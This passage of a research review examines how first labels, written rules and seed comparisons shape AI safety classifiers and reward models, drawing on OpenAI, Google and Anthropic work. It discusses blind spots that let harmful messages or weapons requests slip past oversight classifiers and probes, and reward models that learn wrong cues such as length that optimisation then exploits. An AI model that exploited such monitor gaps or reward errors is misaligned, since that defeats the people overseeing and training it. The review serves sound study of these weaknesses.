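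The team also tried to improve the first model by using 100,000 unlabelled messages from real traffic to train it to represent public and real texts in similar ways. With only public labels, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. With labels from real traffic, the score rose only from 0.621 to 0.632, though the graphic violence score still rose by 0.09. The early advantage mostly disappeared, but both versions received the same later labels, so the test did not capture how a poor first model affects what people label next.

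After several rounds of choosing messages with the model, some subcategories still had very few harmful examples. The team gave GPT-3 the examples they had, asked it for more like them, and sent the results to be labelled. This can add examples to a subgroup that already has a few, but it can't be expected to find a subgroup that has no known examples.

The checks on label quality could also miss errors that the annotators and the model shared. For each category, auditors reviewed ten items that annotators had marked as harmful and ten that the model scored above 0.5, using the second group to estimate recall. A coded threat that an annotator marked as harmless and the model scored at 0.02 would appear in neither group. In another check, the team split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and compared its predictions with the labels in the other half. This can catch occasional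 mistakes, but if annotators consistently marked coded threats as harmless, both models would probably repeat the error.

### Google's few hundred expert labels

By 2025, a language model could make the first judgements itself. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google trains models to find ads that break its policies. Someone writes a prompt that describes a violation, such as clickbait, and a language model uses it to label a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign. The process then groups similar ads within each label. Where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one, it finds pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. About half or more of the experts' labels go into training the next model and the rest into testing it. The process repeats until the model stops improving.

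Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. They compared models trained this way with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers.

| Task and model size | 100,000 crowd labels | A few hundred expert labels | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
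| Simpler task, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder task, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder task, 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

About 40% of the selected ads were violations. If the model flags the same share, a rise in kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 means it went from agreeing with the experts on about 69% of ads to about 79%. That is a large gain from so few labels, at least for the bigger model. But the two sets of labels differed in quality as well as in how Google chose the ads. The crowd workers' kappa with the experts was only 0.59 on the simpler task and 0.41 on the harder one. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the selection method.

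The method can correct some of the first model's misses. Before fine-tuning, that model finds only a small share of the violations, but if it labels one ad clickbait and a near-copy benign, an expert will probably see both. If the first model labels a whole subgroup benign, the mistake is harder to correct. Suppose Google used this process on the running example, and the first model labeled every coded threat harmless. The notes about the recipient's children would sit among harmless notes about schools, and no expert would see them because there would be no flagged message nearby to form a pair.

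The test would miss them too, because Krause and Chang drew the test ads from the same pairs as the training ads. The kappa of 0.56 measures the model's performance on ads that are hard for the current model to classify, and is little evidence of its performance on ads that it confidently passes. Krause and Chang also didn't compare different first prompts, so their experiments can't show how much the wording affects the final model.

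### Anthropic's written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first labelled examples with written rules. The aim was to stop AI systems from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People wrote a constitution that listed harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model trained to comply with any request wrote questions for each entry, then harmful and harmless answers. Other programs removed accidental refusals, translated and paraphrased the texts, and made other changes to their form. The team added harmless material from outside contractors and trained classifiers on the combined texts.

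In this process, the label follows mainly from the rule that produced the text, so no annotator has to recognise a dangerous question among thousands of ordinary ones. The rarity of such questions is no longer an obstacle because the model can write as many examples as the team wants. The team chooses the next examples by changing the rules or asking for new variations, instead of using the usual selection loop.

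Sharma and colleagues came closer than the other company teams to varying the first examples of a modern oversight classifier. For a system focused on chemical weapons, they retrained without the examples generated from the harmless list but kept the contractors' harmless material. Including the list's examples improved detection of harmful requests by more than 40%. These harmless examples helped because the team set each classifier's threshold to limit false alarms. A classifier that gives high scores to ordinary chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more real weapons requests.

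The researchers also divided the harmless list into three parts: harmless chemistry, harmless subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as other crimes, which this classifier was supposed to ignore. Removing any of the three made the classifiers worse. A gap in the first examples therefore measurably weakened even these modern classifiers, which started from a pretrained language model and had a large amount of other data.

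The team didn't change the harmful list, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifier would still catch requests about acquiring restricted chemicals if, for example, the rule about them were removed. The team measured overall detection, not detection for each rule, and didn't test whether more labelling would have repaired the damage.

### What moves into the rules and the generator

Written rules are easier to check for gaps than examples are. A reviewer can read a list of 50 forbidden subjects and notice that one is missing, which nobody could do with 100,000 messages. A company can then add the missing rule and quickly generate examples of it. Sharma and colleagues used a similar process to reduce false alarms. In early experiments, they found harmless subjects that the classifier tended to block, added them to the rules as allowed subjects, and retrained it.

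But a list can omit a kind of harm just as a search can. If someone writes "threats of violence" in a rule while thinking only of open threats, the list will look complete to them. The training data will then include coded threats only if the generating model writes some when asked for threats. It may produce a few hundred variations on "I will hurt you" and no coded threats such as friendly notes about schools. Markov and colleagues wrote in 2022 that model-written text might not be diverse enough to match the real world. Newer models write more varied text, but what they write still depends on the request. Translation and paraphrase don't solve this, because a paraphrase of an open threat is usually another open threat.

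The generator can also get labels wrong. For the chemical weapons system, Sharma and colleagues left out a set of examples that another automated process had produced, because its supposedly benign examples were too similar to the forbidden ones. A subtler mistake might go unnoticed and affect every example generated from a rule, whereas a tired annotator's mistakes affect only some examples.

A classifier's judgements of harm depend partly on how its starting model was trained. Sharma and colleagues trained the same classifier from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the version that had only learned to predict text gave the best results. Starting from a version already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless gave worse results, probably because its broader definition of harm conflicted with the narrow one in the constitution. For instance, it might classify any discussion of explosives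 as harmful. These earlier judgements can't be found by reading the constitution.

Rules can also lose detail when someone rewrites them for a machine. Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *General Hazard Detection*, built a dataset for checking photographs of roads, building sites and warehouses against safety regulations. To make the rules easier for people and models to interpret, they removed clauses containing words such as "except" and "unless". That makes labels more consistent, but a model trained on them can't learn the exceptions. They also found the photographs by keyword search, so even with written rules, the dataset could still lack examples that the keywords missed. The task is different from screening an AI system, but a company that simplifies its policy could lose exceptions in the same way.

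On balance, written rules reduce the problem of rarity and make some omissions easier to see and fix. The remaining gaps come from what the rule writers didn't think of, as with a keyword list, and from how the models interpreted the rules. The second kind is newer, and finding it requires reading the generated examples as well as the rules.

### Classifiers that read the policy each time

Some classifiers don't need training examples for a particular policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads a written policy together with the content it is judging, so a developer can change the policy without retraining. Google has used similar methods for ads. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions that people have checked.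 *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (2025) describes a second system, which gives a language model relevant examples and reasoning when it judges an ad. Google reports that this lets it act on a new type of violation within days.

A team can quickly correct a known gap in these systems. Once it learns about coded threats, it can add a paragraph to the policy or a few examples, and the change applies to the next message. The new instruction doesn't have to compete with an old training set built for that policy. But the team still has to discover the coded threats first, and the model's general training still affects how it interprets the policy.

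A written instruction may also be less effective than examples. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that was given a written prompt. The trained classifiers resisted misuse better, even when the prompt included 32 examples. Adding more examples to the prompt generally improved the larger model's results. But the prompt described the task fairly briefly, while the examples came from a detailed constitution, so part of the improvement may come from information that a longer prompt could have supplied.

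Checking every message against a written policy takes a lot of compute, so a company may still use a fast trained classifier to decide which messages need checking. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI has used a classifier like this to find messages about high-risk subjects such as biology, and sends only those to a system that uses more compute. If the fast classifier consistently misses some kind of message, those messages are never checked against the policy. Such misses are less likely, though still possible, when the classifier looks for a broad topic such as biology, because a topic is easier to recognise than harmful intent.

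### Probes on internal activations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* is Anthropic's successor to the 2025 system. It still generates examples from rules, but adds a linear probe. The probe uses activations, the internal numbers the protected model produces as it processes a conversation. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for harm. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has to calculate the activations anyway.

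Anthropic's probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. Cunningham and colleagues trained it on about a quarter of their generated data and found that more data didn't help. They tested it on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get information about weapons of mass destruction. No classifier had been trained on any conversations from these people. About 1.4% of the attempts succeeded against the best probe. That probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

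The finding that more data didn't help shows only that the probe had learned what it could from this supply of examples, which may still have omitted some kinds of harm. Another thousand examples generated from the same rules might not improve the probe, even if ten examples of an omitted kind would change its behaviour.

The probe and the ordinary classifiers learned from the same generated data, but the probe's scores had a lower rank correlation with the Haiku classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores had with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's blocked more attempts than using either model alone. Some misses therefore depend on the type of model as well as on the first examples, and a team can reduce them without new data. Averaging probably won't help if neither model has learned anything about a kind of harm.

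In the final system, the probe scores every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. In a test on real traffic from December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. This arrangement is efficient, but the second classifier never checks conversations that the probe scores low. If a company also took its new training examples only from the 5.5%, it would recreate the flag-only loop.

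Probes can also learn from much smaller sets, such as the ten harmful prompts per kind of harm mentioned in the previous section. This makes it easy to add a probe for a new subgroup once someone has identified that subgroup. But probes can learn superficial patterns, so a high score on prompts from the same generator as the training prompts is weak evidence of wider coverage.

### Harms that were absent from training

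Tests on new examples don't necessarily include new kinds of harm. The 2025 Anthropic system blocked about 95% of a test set of attempts to obtain chemical weapons information, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. The test set included 5,681 attempts in forms absent from the training data, so the result is strong evidence that the classifiers could recognise a familiar danger when its form changed. But every attempt concerned one of ten questions about chemical weapons, the subject of the constitution. The developers had deliberately left out other harms, so the result can't show what happens when someone omits a harm by accident.

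An average can hide large differences even within the intended subject. In an earlier trial, Anthropic invited people to extract answers to ten questions about weapons of mass destruction, and participants submitted 113 reports. Four reports contained at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. These differences may reflect the questions' difficulty or the scoring method rather than gaps in the training examples. Sharma and colleagues didn't report how many examples the generator had written on each subject, which would help distinguish these explanations.

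The chemical weapons classifiers also raised false alarms unevenly, wrongly flagging 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26% from a test written for experts. The developers attribute the gap to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry, and larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. A harmless list with more graduate-level chemistry might also have helped, but the developers didn't test this separately.

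The most direct measurement of the effect of omitting a harm is the topic-removal experiment in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, where performance fell sharply only on copyright violations. Silcock and Löwe's experiment comes closest to fully testing lock-in for harmful content, but it used academic data and a small model. No published study seems to have started a deployed oversight classifier from different seed sets, continued its normal rounds of labelling and measured whether the final versions missed different subgroups.

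A company that uses written rules could run such a test fairly cheaply. It could delete the rule for one type of harm, generate training data without it, and train a second classifier alongside the usual one. Each classifier would then choose messages from the same traffic for people to label, with equal labelling budgets. A third classifier would also start from the reduced rules, but its added messages would be chosen at random. The company would then test all three on examples of the deleted harm that people had collected independently. To make the test realistic, it would also have to delete related examples, because a similar rule might still lead the generator to write about the missing harm.

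## How do the first comparisons shape a reward model?

Classifiers trained on the Waseem tweets treated "football" as a sign of abuse because the two occurred together in the training examples. A reward model can make the same kind of mistake because each comparison records which of two answers someone preferred but not why. The first comparisons may fit several reasons equally well. Later comparisons can show which reason was right only if they include cases where the reasons favor different answers.

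### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answers a and b to the same prompt have scores r(a) and r(b), the chance that a person prefers a is

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make a loss as small as possible. For one comparison, the loss is

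loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

The loss on a comparison is 0.05 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 3 points higher than the other, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 3.05 if it scores the preferred answer 3 points lower. The gradient on the two scores is also about 20 times as large when the model is wrong by 3 points as when it is right by 3 points. A single comparison that contradicts a confident prediction can therefore correct the model substantially, but only if someone makes that comparison.

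### When the better answer is always the longer one

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length, and the people comparing answers care only about accuracy. In every early pair, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and people prefer it 95% of the time.

The better answer's lead in every early pair is w₁ + w₂, so the data fix this sum at about 3 but say nothing about how to divide it. Three possible models fit equally well:

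| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Chance given to the more accurate answer when it is longer | Chance given to the more accurate answer when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

All three models would score the same on a test set drawn from the same source as the early pairs. They differ only on pairs where one answer is more accurate and the other is longer. On those pairs, the accurate answer's reward minus the longer answer's reward is w₁ − w₂.

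If the reward model weights length and accuracy equally, it predicts 50% for a pair in which the longer answer is less accurate. Uncertainty sampling therefore selects the pair, and its label shifts weight from length to accuracy. If all the weight is on length, the model confidently prefers the wrong answer, and uncertainty sampling skips the pair, just as it skipped the coded threat that scored 0.02. Another thousand pairs in which the longer answer is also more accurate would give a more precise estimate of the sum of the two weights but would not change how that sum is divided between them.

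Labelling randomly chosen pairs could fix this quickly. Suppose accuracy and length conflict in ten of 1,000 of these pairs, and people prefer the accurate answer in nine of the ten. In the best fit, w₁ − w₂ is then about 2.2, with weights of about 2.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on length. A real reward model has millions or billions of weights, so ten pairs may not be enough.

Several reward models can fit the same comparisons, and which one training produces depends partly on how strongly the model represents each feature. Suppose the weights on length and accuracy both start at zero, but a typical difference in length is three times as large in the model's representation as a typical difference in accuracy. The weight on length then grows three times as fast and is multiplied by a difference three times as large, so length affects the score nine times as much. The model gives an accurate but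 shorter answer only an 8% chance of being preferred to a longer, less accurate one, even though nobody preferred an answer for its length.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a general version of the problem as part of a proof. Suppose the labelled pairs leave some combination of weights undetermined, but labels on the whole pool would determine it. Then another set of weights predicts every labelled pair equally well but reverses the preference on some unlabelled pair. More labels on the labelled pairs cannot distinguish the two sets of weights.

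### High test accuracy, poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found the same mistake in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward, then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

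| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding examples, the spoon almost always approached the patient's mouth from the front, so moving it further in that direction nearly always brought it closer. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. The robot trained on it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The reward model scored this behaviour at 277, compared with 124 for the robot trained on the true reward, so the fault was in the reward model and not in the robot's training.

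Irrelevant inputs made the problem worse. In the reaching task, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the reward model's input, the robot did far better, although accuracy on test pairs improved only slightly. A developer cannot remove length from a reward model's input in the same way, because the input is the whole answer.

These were small models with synthetic labels, and each reward model was finished before the robot's training began. The experiment therefore shows that tens of thousands of comparisons can leave a serious error in place if they all come from the same source. It doesn't show whether comparisons of the trained robot's behaviour would have removed the error, though a person who saw the spoon behind the patient's head would presumably have objected.

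### Choosing which pairs people compare

Some selection rules are much better than others at finding a pair that exposes such an error. Zhao and Jun built a pool of 100 artificial pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had a clear winner, and the other 40 were close calls that shared one direction in which the clear-cut pairs varied little. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the close calls and seldom tested the other directions. As a result, after 20,000 labels it had settled significantly fewer preferences than random sampling, meaning that fewer of its predicted leads were larger than their margins of error. An unsettled prediction could still be right.

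Their alternative rule subtracts the size of the predicted lead from each pair's margin of error and picks the pair with the largest result. In the two-feature example, the model with all its weight on length predicts a 3-point lead for the longer answer. But no labelled pair has tested w₁ − w₂, so the margin of error is unlimited and the rule picks the pair at once. Dasgupta's learner avoided the trap in the same way, by keeping every cut-off that fitted the labels.

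On real comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the new rule beat random sampling and four other methods. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but nearly caught up, so its slow start did little lasting harm to overall accuracy in this test. The test trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model, which makes margins of error fairly easy to calculate. They are much harder to estimate when training changes the whole model.

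One approximation is to sample several reward models that fit the labels and look for disagreement. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses information gain, which is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the average of their individual uncertainties. Suppose there are two sampled models, one that scores only accuracy and one that scores only length. When a more accurate answer is compared with a longer one, the models predict a 95% and a 5% chance that the more accurate answer is preferred. Their average prediction of 50% has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and each model's own prediction has about 0.3 bits, so the gain is about 0.7 bits. If the two answers are equally good and the same length, both models predict 50% and the gain is zero. Uncertainty sampling based on the average prediction can't distinguish these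 cases.

In tests on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 synthetic labels each, information gain was the only rule for choosing pairs to label that matched or beat random choice with all five ways of sampling models. It still depends on the sampled models disagreeing about a pair. If they all judge mainly by length, perhaps because they share a starting point, the information gain is close to zero and no labeler sees the pair.

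Results with language models are mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection of comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. At each step, the current model wrote new answers and an AI judge compared some of them. The active rule selected prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then picked the pairs with the largest predicted gap in quality. It gave no consistent advantage over random pairs and made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long. The exception was Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained for harmlessness on random pairs. The active rule prevented this with two of the judges. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much bigger ones.

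Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For every prompt, they collected answers from 30 language models, predicted a score and a margin of error for each answer, and had an AI judge compare one pair. They used the resulting datasets to train a new reward model and, separately, a language model. The table shows improvements over the untrained starting model on a reward-model benchmark and on the average of four language-model benchmarks.

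| How the program picks a pair | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two answers that both seem likely to be best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| A likely best answer and a likely worst one | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for language models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was no better than choosing at random for the reward model, and worse for the language model. The rules that favoured a large gap did best. Oh and colleagues' rule also favoured large gaps, but its candidates all came from one model and may have differed too little for the choice to matter.

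Large-gap rules may be better at finding blind spots, because they show the judge the answers that the current model scores lowest. If the model scores answers only by their length, such a rule pairs the longest answer with the shortest. When the shortest is the accurate one, the judge's verdict exposes the error. This is an inference, since neither paper left a kind of answer out of the first comparisons to test whether the model recovered.

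In *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains*, Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli (2025) studied the cold start in preference learning, on which they knew of no earlier research. Their program finds the direction in which the items vary most, ranks pairs along it and trains a first model on those rankings before asking a simulated judge to compare any pairs. On data about credit, careers and social status, this worked better than active learning without that first step. The method suits data in which many measurements reflect one underlying factor, such as wealth. Chatbot answers might vary most in length, and the model would then learn to judge by length before anyone had compared two answers.

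### From a verified seed set to 26 million pairs

Developers of large reward models no longer need people to compare every pair. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. They started from a seed set of about 80,000 pairs. People verified some of these, called gold pairs, under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and running code to see whether it worked. Language models labelled the rest, called silver pairs.

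In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and tested it on the gold ones. The program then searched a pool of unverified pairs for ones similar to the gold pairs, retrieving more for harder gold pairs: eight if the model got the gold pair wrong, four if it was right with 60% confidence and one if it was right with 90%. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar gold pairs as examples. This stage produced about a million pairs.

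The second stage covered tens of millions more pairs and involved no people. If the best reward model from the first stage assigned high enough confidence to a pair's existing label, the team kept that label without checking it again. The team also used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, to help decide what to keep.

The gold pairs therefore affect the process at several points. The program uses them to determine where to look for more data, the language models use them as a guide for judging that data, and they determine which version of the reward model filters the rest. The final training set has more than 300 pairs for each one in the seed set. The best 8-billion-parameter model beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks, and a version with 1.7 billion parameters had a higher average than an older model with 70 billion. Liu and colleagues report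 experiments confirming that the human labels and the strict protocol contributed to these results.

The search for difficult pairs can strengthen a weak area only if the gold set includes it. If no gold pair contrasts a short, accurate answer with a long, inaccurate one, a reward model that favors length makes no visible error on the gold set, and nothing prompts a search for such pairs. In the second stage, if a public dataset wrongly prefers the long answer, the reward model confidently scores that answer higher too, and the label stays. If the dataset rightly prefers the short answer, the reward model's scores contradict the label, and the pair may go to language models that can confirm it. Some of the missing evidence may therefore get through, along with all the wrong labels that match the reward model's error. This is deduced from the procedure, not measured.

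Teams that reuse a popular seed set can also inherit its omissions. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) began with the same 80,000 public pairs, kept about 29,000 that were difficult for a small model, balanced them by type of task, and ended with about 5,700. The last filter kept a pair only if the judgments of a larger model, Qwen3-Max, consistently matched its label under at least one set of criteria that Qwen3-Max had written. This removes many mistaken labels, but it also removes cases in which a person noticed something that Qwen3-Max misses. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on one popular benchmark shared a base model or had very similar training data, so agreement among such models is weak evidence that they are right.

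### What optimisation does to a small error

A reward model's errors matter more than you would expect from its test accuracy, because training another model on its scores can magnify them. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the score while the answers get worse.

The usual training objective rewards high scores and penalises moving far from the starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution to this objective, which multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(β × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means stronger optimisation. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain long, useless padding, and the reward model overrates them by 3 points but scores all other answers equally.

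| Strength of optimisation (β) | Share of answers that are padded | Share of random pairs with one padded and one ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1% | 2% |
| 1 | 17% | 28% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 99% | 2% |

Before training, the error affects about 2% of comparisons and could easily go unnoticed in a test. At a β of 2, it affects most of what the model writes.

The last column shows why fresh comparisons can help. If people compare answers from the newly trained model, about 30% of the pairs at moderate strength set a padded answer against an ordinary one. Optimisation has in effect found the overrated answers for people to judge, much as relevance feedback would. But if training goes too far before anyone looks, nearly every pair contains two padded answers, and comparing them can't show whether padding is good. Including some answers from the older model would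 restore the contrast.

New comparisons help much less with answers the reward model underrates, because of the one-sided loop described earlier. If a kind of answer starts at 1% of all answers and the reward model scores it 3 points too low, its share falls to about one in 2,000 at a β of 1 and one in 40,000 at a β of 2.

Collecting new comparisons won't correct a reward model either if the person or program judging the answers misses the same flaws as before. Oh and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training, but used a fixed AI judge in each run. With the weakest judge, some trained models won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting versions, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 percentage points. Stronger judges generally led to smaller apparent gains and smaller drops in accuracy.

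*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which larger reward models, more training data and combinations of several reward models all reduced over-optimisation. But in the two-feature example, more training pairs of the original kind would still leave the weight on length.

### What the base model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so its weights don't start at zero. In the two-feature example, every training step on the early pairs adds the same amount to both weights, so their sum rises to 3 but their difference stays the same. If the base model starts with the weight on length 2 points above the weight on accuracy, training ends with weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 2.5 on length. The reward model then gives the accurate but shorter answer a 12% chance of being preferred.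 If the weight on accuracy had started 2 points higher instead, training on the same comparisons would make that chance 88%.

Christian and colleagues found something similar in ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

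The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In further runs with up to 106,000 comparisons from another source, the gap largely disappeared after roughly 100,000. A reward model built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. So later labels can reduce an inherited slant, but it may take many of them, and they don't always remove it completely.

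Kumar and colleagues found that the labels had a much stronger influence. They added short statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to answers and checked whether the reward model's preference changed. Their main dataset came from a legal advice forum on Reddit, where users' votes supplied the comparisons. A model built on Llama 2 and trained on this dataset preferred an answer with "I am a woman" to the identical answer without it 98.8% of the time. Adding the statement only to the worse answer lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

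Before this training, the base models differed in their preferences about race and gender, but afterwards, models trained on the same comparisons had similar preferences. Those trained on Reddit comparisons consistently favoured "I am a woman" over "I am a man", and tended to favour "I am black" over the other racial statements. Models trained on Anthropic's comparisons generally preferred answers with no statement of race or gender. Kumar and colleagues concluded that most of the bias came from the comparisons rather than the base model.

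In both studies, training on the same comparisons brought different base models closer together. The studies differ in how much of the original difference remained, and the number of labels doesn't explain this, since each Reddit dataset had only on the order of 10,000 comparisons. A plausible explanation is that the Reddit comparisons contained strong cues related to personal statements, whereas ordinary preference data seldom bear on whether "freedom" is a better one-word answer than "love". The base model would then matter most where the comparisons provide the least information. Neither study tested this explanation, and they also measured the base models' preferences differently.

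The base model therefore complicates any test for lock-in. If a reward model still scores a kind of answer too low after many rounds of comparison, the first comparisons may have omitted it, or the base model may have undervalued it from the start. To tell these causes apart, a developer would have to vary the first comparisons while keeping the base model fixed, then repeat the test with another base model.

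## Do the first judges set the standard for everyone after them?

Even a seed set that includes coded threats won't help if the first labellers mark them all as harmless. The mistake can persist after those labellers leave, because teams often turn the first judgements into written instructions, then hire and train later labellers to match them.

### How researchers' judgements reach hired labellers

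OpenAI documented taking this route in its early work on reward models, in response to an earlier failure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), hired labellers picked the best of several summaries of Reddit posts and made the same choice as the researchers only 38% of the time. The labellers liked summaries that copied from the original text, and the resulting model copied heavily. The researchers disagreed with the labellers that its summaries were good.

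For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers, discussed disagreements and wrote instructions for a larger group. New labellers did paid practice comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept people who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It defined its goal as summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments".

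The researchers' own judgements also influenced which reward model they used. For each labeller, they found the confidence level above which they expected 80% agreement with their own choices. They then compared reward models using only labels above that level.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar screen for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers hired about 40 people, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings.

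| Project | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 2020 | Labellers with researchers | 77% |
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other, after discussion | About 95% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened labellers with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened labellers with each other | 77.3% |

These figures suggest a looser standard than the screening implies. In the summary project, the researchers disagreed with each other about as often as the labellers disagreed with them, so labellers had no precise standard to copy until the researchers had discussed a comparison. For InstructGPT, the people who skipped the screening test agreed with each other more than those who passed it, so the test can't explain why the unscreened group agreed.

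Ouyang and colleagues also split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The small drop shows that the models learned more than a few individuals' tastes. But the experiment didn't test how well the models would predict the choices of people whom the screening had excluded.

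The written instructions may have had more influence than the hiring. The InstructGPT team told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and suspected that this was partly why the model hedged on simple questions. Examples in instructions can have a similar effect. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) found short, repeated word patterns in the examples that dataset creators show to crowd workers, who can easily notice and follow these patterns.

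### What recent teams report

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of training from human feedback, listed agreement with experts as one of two standard criteria for screening labellers. Several papers from 2026 describe how teams reach a common standard, though most come from academic or specialist projects and may not reflect what the largest AI companies do.

For the safety classifier in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), six university students labelled the same 30 prompts, and the team then finalised its guidelines. Each student went on to label about 320 prompts from a different part of the range in which earlier models had been uncertain. This covers the range evenly, but each part depends on one person's judgement. If one student was unusually strict, the classifier may have learned a stricter standard for that part.

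Other teams corrected their annotators along the way. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers safety in African languages, used three native speakers for each language. Where agreement was low, the team told the annotators and asked them to check their labels, without saying which ones were in dispute. Agreement on whether items were safe then became nearly perfect. The review probably removed careless mistakes, but annotators may also have moved towards the answers they expected from the others. In *Applicability Condition Extraction for Therapeutic Drug-Disease Relations* (2026), one of the researchers settled disputes between two student annotators and sent them the corrections. Agreement rose from 61% at first to 86% in the last batch. Such corrections teach annotators the researcher's reading of the task, whether or not it is right.

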